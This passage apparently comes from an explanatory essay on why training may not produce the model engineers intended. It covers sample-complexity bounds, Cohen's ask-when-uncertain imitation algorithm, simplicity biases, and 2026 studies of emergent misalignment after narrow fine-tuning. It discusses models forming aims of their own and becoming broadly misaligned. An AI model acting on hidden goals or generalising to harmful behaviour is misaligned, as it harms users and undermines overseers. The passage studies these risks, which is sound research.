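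n ≥ log(K/δ)/p

A class whose models are each described by a million bits has at most 2^1,000,000 members. With p and δ both at 1%, about 69 million examples are enough. Doubling the number of bits roughly doubles this figure, so a more expressive class can need more data for the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and networks often need far fewer examples. But even 69 million examples would leave rival models that are wrong on slightly less than 1% of inputs, and Demski mainly worries about rare, catastrophic errors.

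If a rival never disagrees with the intended model on the training distribution, p is zero and no amount of data from that distribution can rule the rival out. Engineers then have to change the distribution, as the CoinRun experimenters did. A little variety was enough in that game, but engineers can't use the formula to work out which kind of variety a new task needs.

Another approach is to keep several candidates instead of selecting one. Michael Cohen has proposed an algorithm that learns to imitate a person, keeps the most probable models and asks the person what to do whenever they disagree. Demski objected that an expressive class is not enough, because a good model must also stay among the candidates, perhaps the top hundred. Cohen answered that his guarantee covers the whole run, but conceded that nobody could carry out the ideal version in practice. For neural networks, Demski expected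 the approach to require training and running many separate copies. If all the copies learned to run right in CoinRun, they would never disagree about the coin, so the algorithm would never ask the person about it.

Simplicity is harder to use as a guide. If we could prove that a model with aims of its own is always more complex than one without, engineers could avoid such aims by choosing the simplest model that fits. Demski says nobody knows how to prove this. A system that predicts people must already describe goals and planning, so an aim of its own may add little complexity. Another participant in the discussion noted that even a proof about program length might not apply to the biases of neural networks.

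Different experiments also suggest different meanings of "simple". Sagawa and colleagues' networks seemed to learn solutions that required memorising fewer examples, while Hahn and Rofin's transformers tended to learn functions that are less sensitive to changes in the input. In fine-tuning, the simplest solution may be the one that changes the weights least. These biases may favour different solutions, and none of them is a bias towards what the engineers intended.

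The path of training also matters, at least in where it stops. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned the task they were fine-tuned on before they became broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. They then trained a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. No schedule gave clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower loss, so changing the schedule didn't lead to a narrow solution in that experiment, although Kaczér and colleagues came close to one by changing the data.

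The effect of model size on emergent misalignment is also unsettled. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). Kaczér and colleagues cite other researchers who produced it consistently in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The results may differ because the studies used different training data or different standards for calling the effect consistent.

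According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so broadly. Some attribute it to a harmful persona already present in the model, others to the intent the examples imply, and others to the training process itself. Because the studies use different training set-ups, nobody can yet test these explanations directly against one another.
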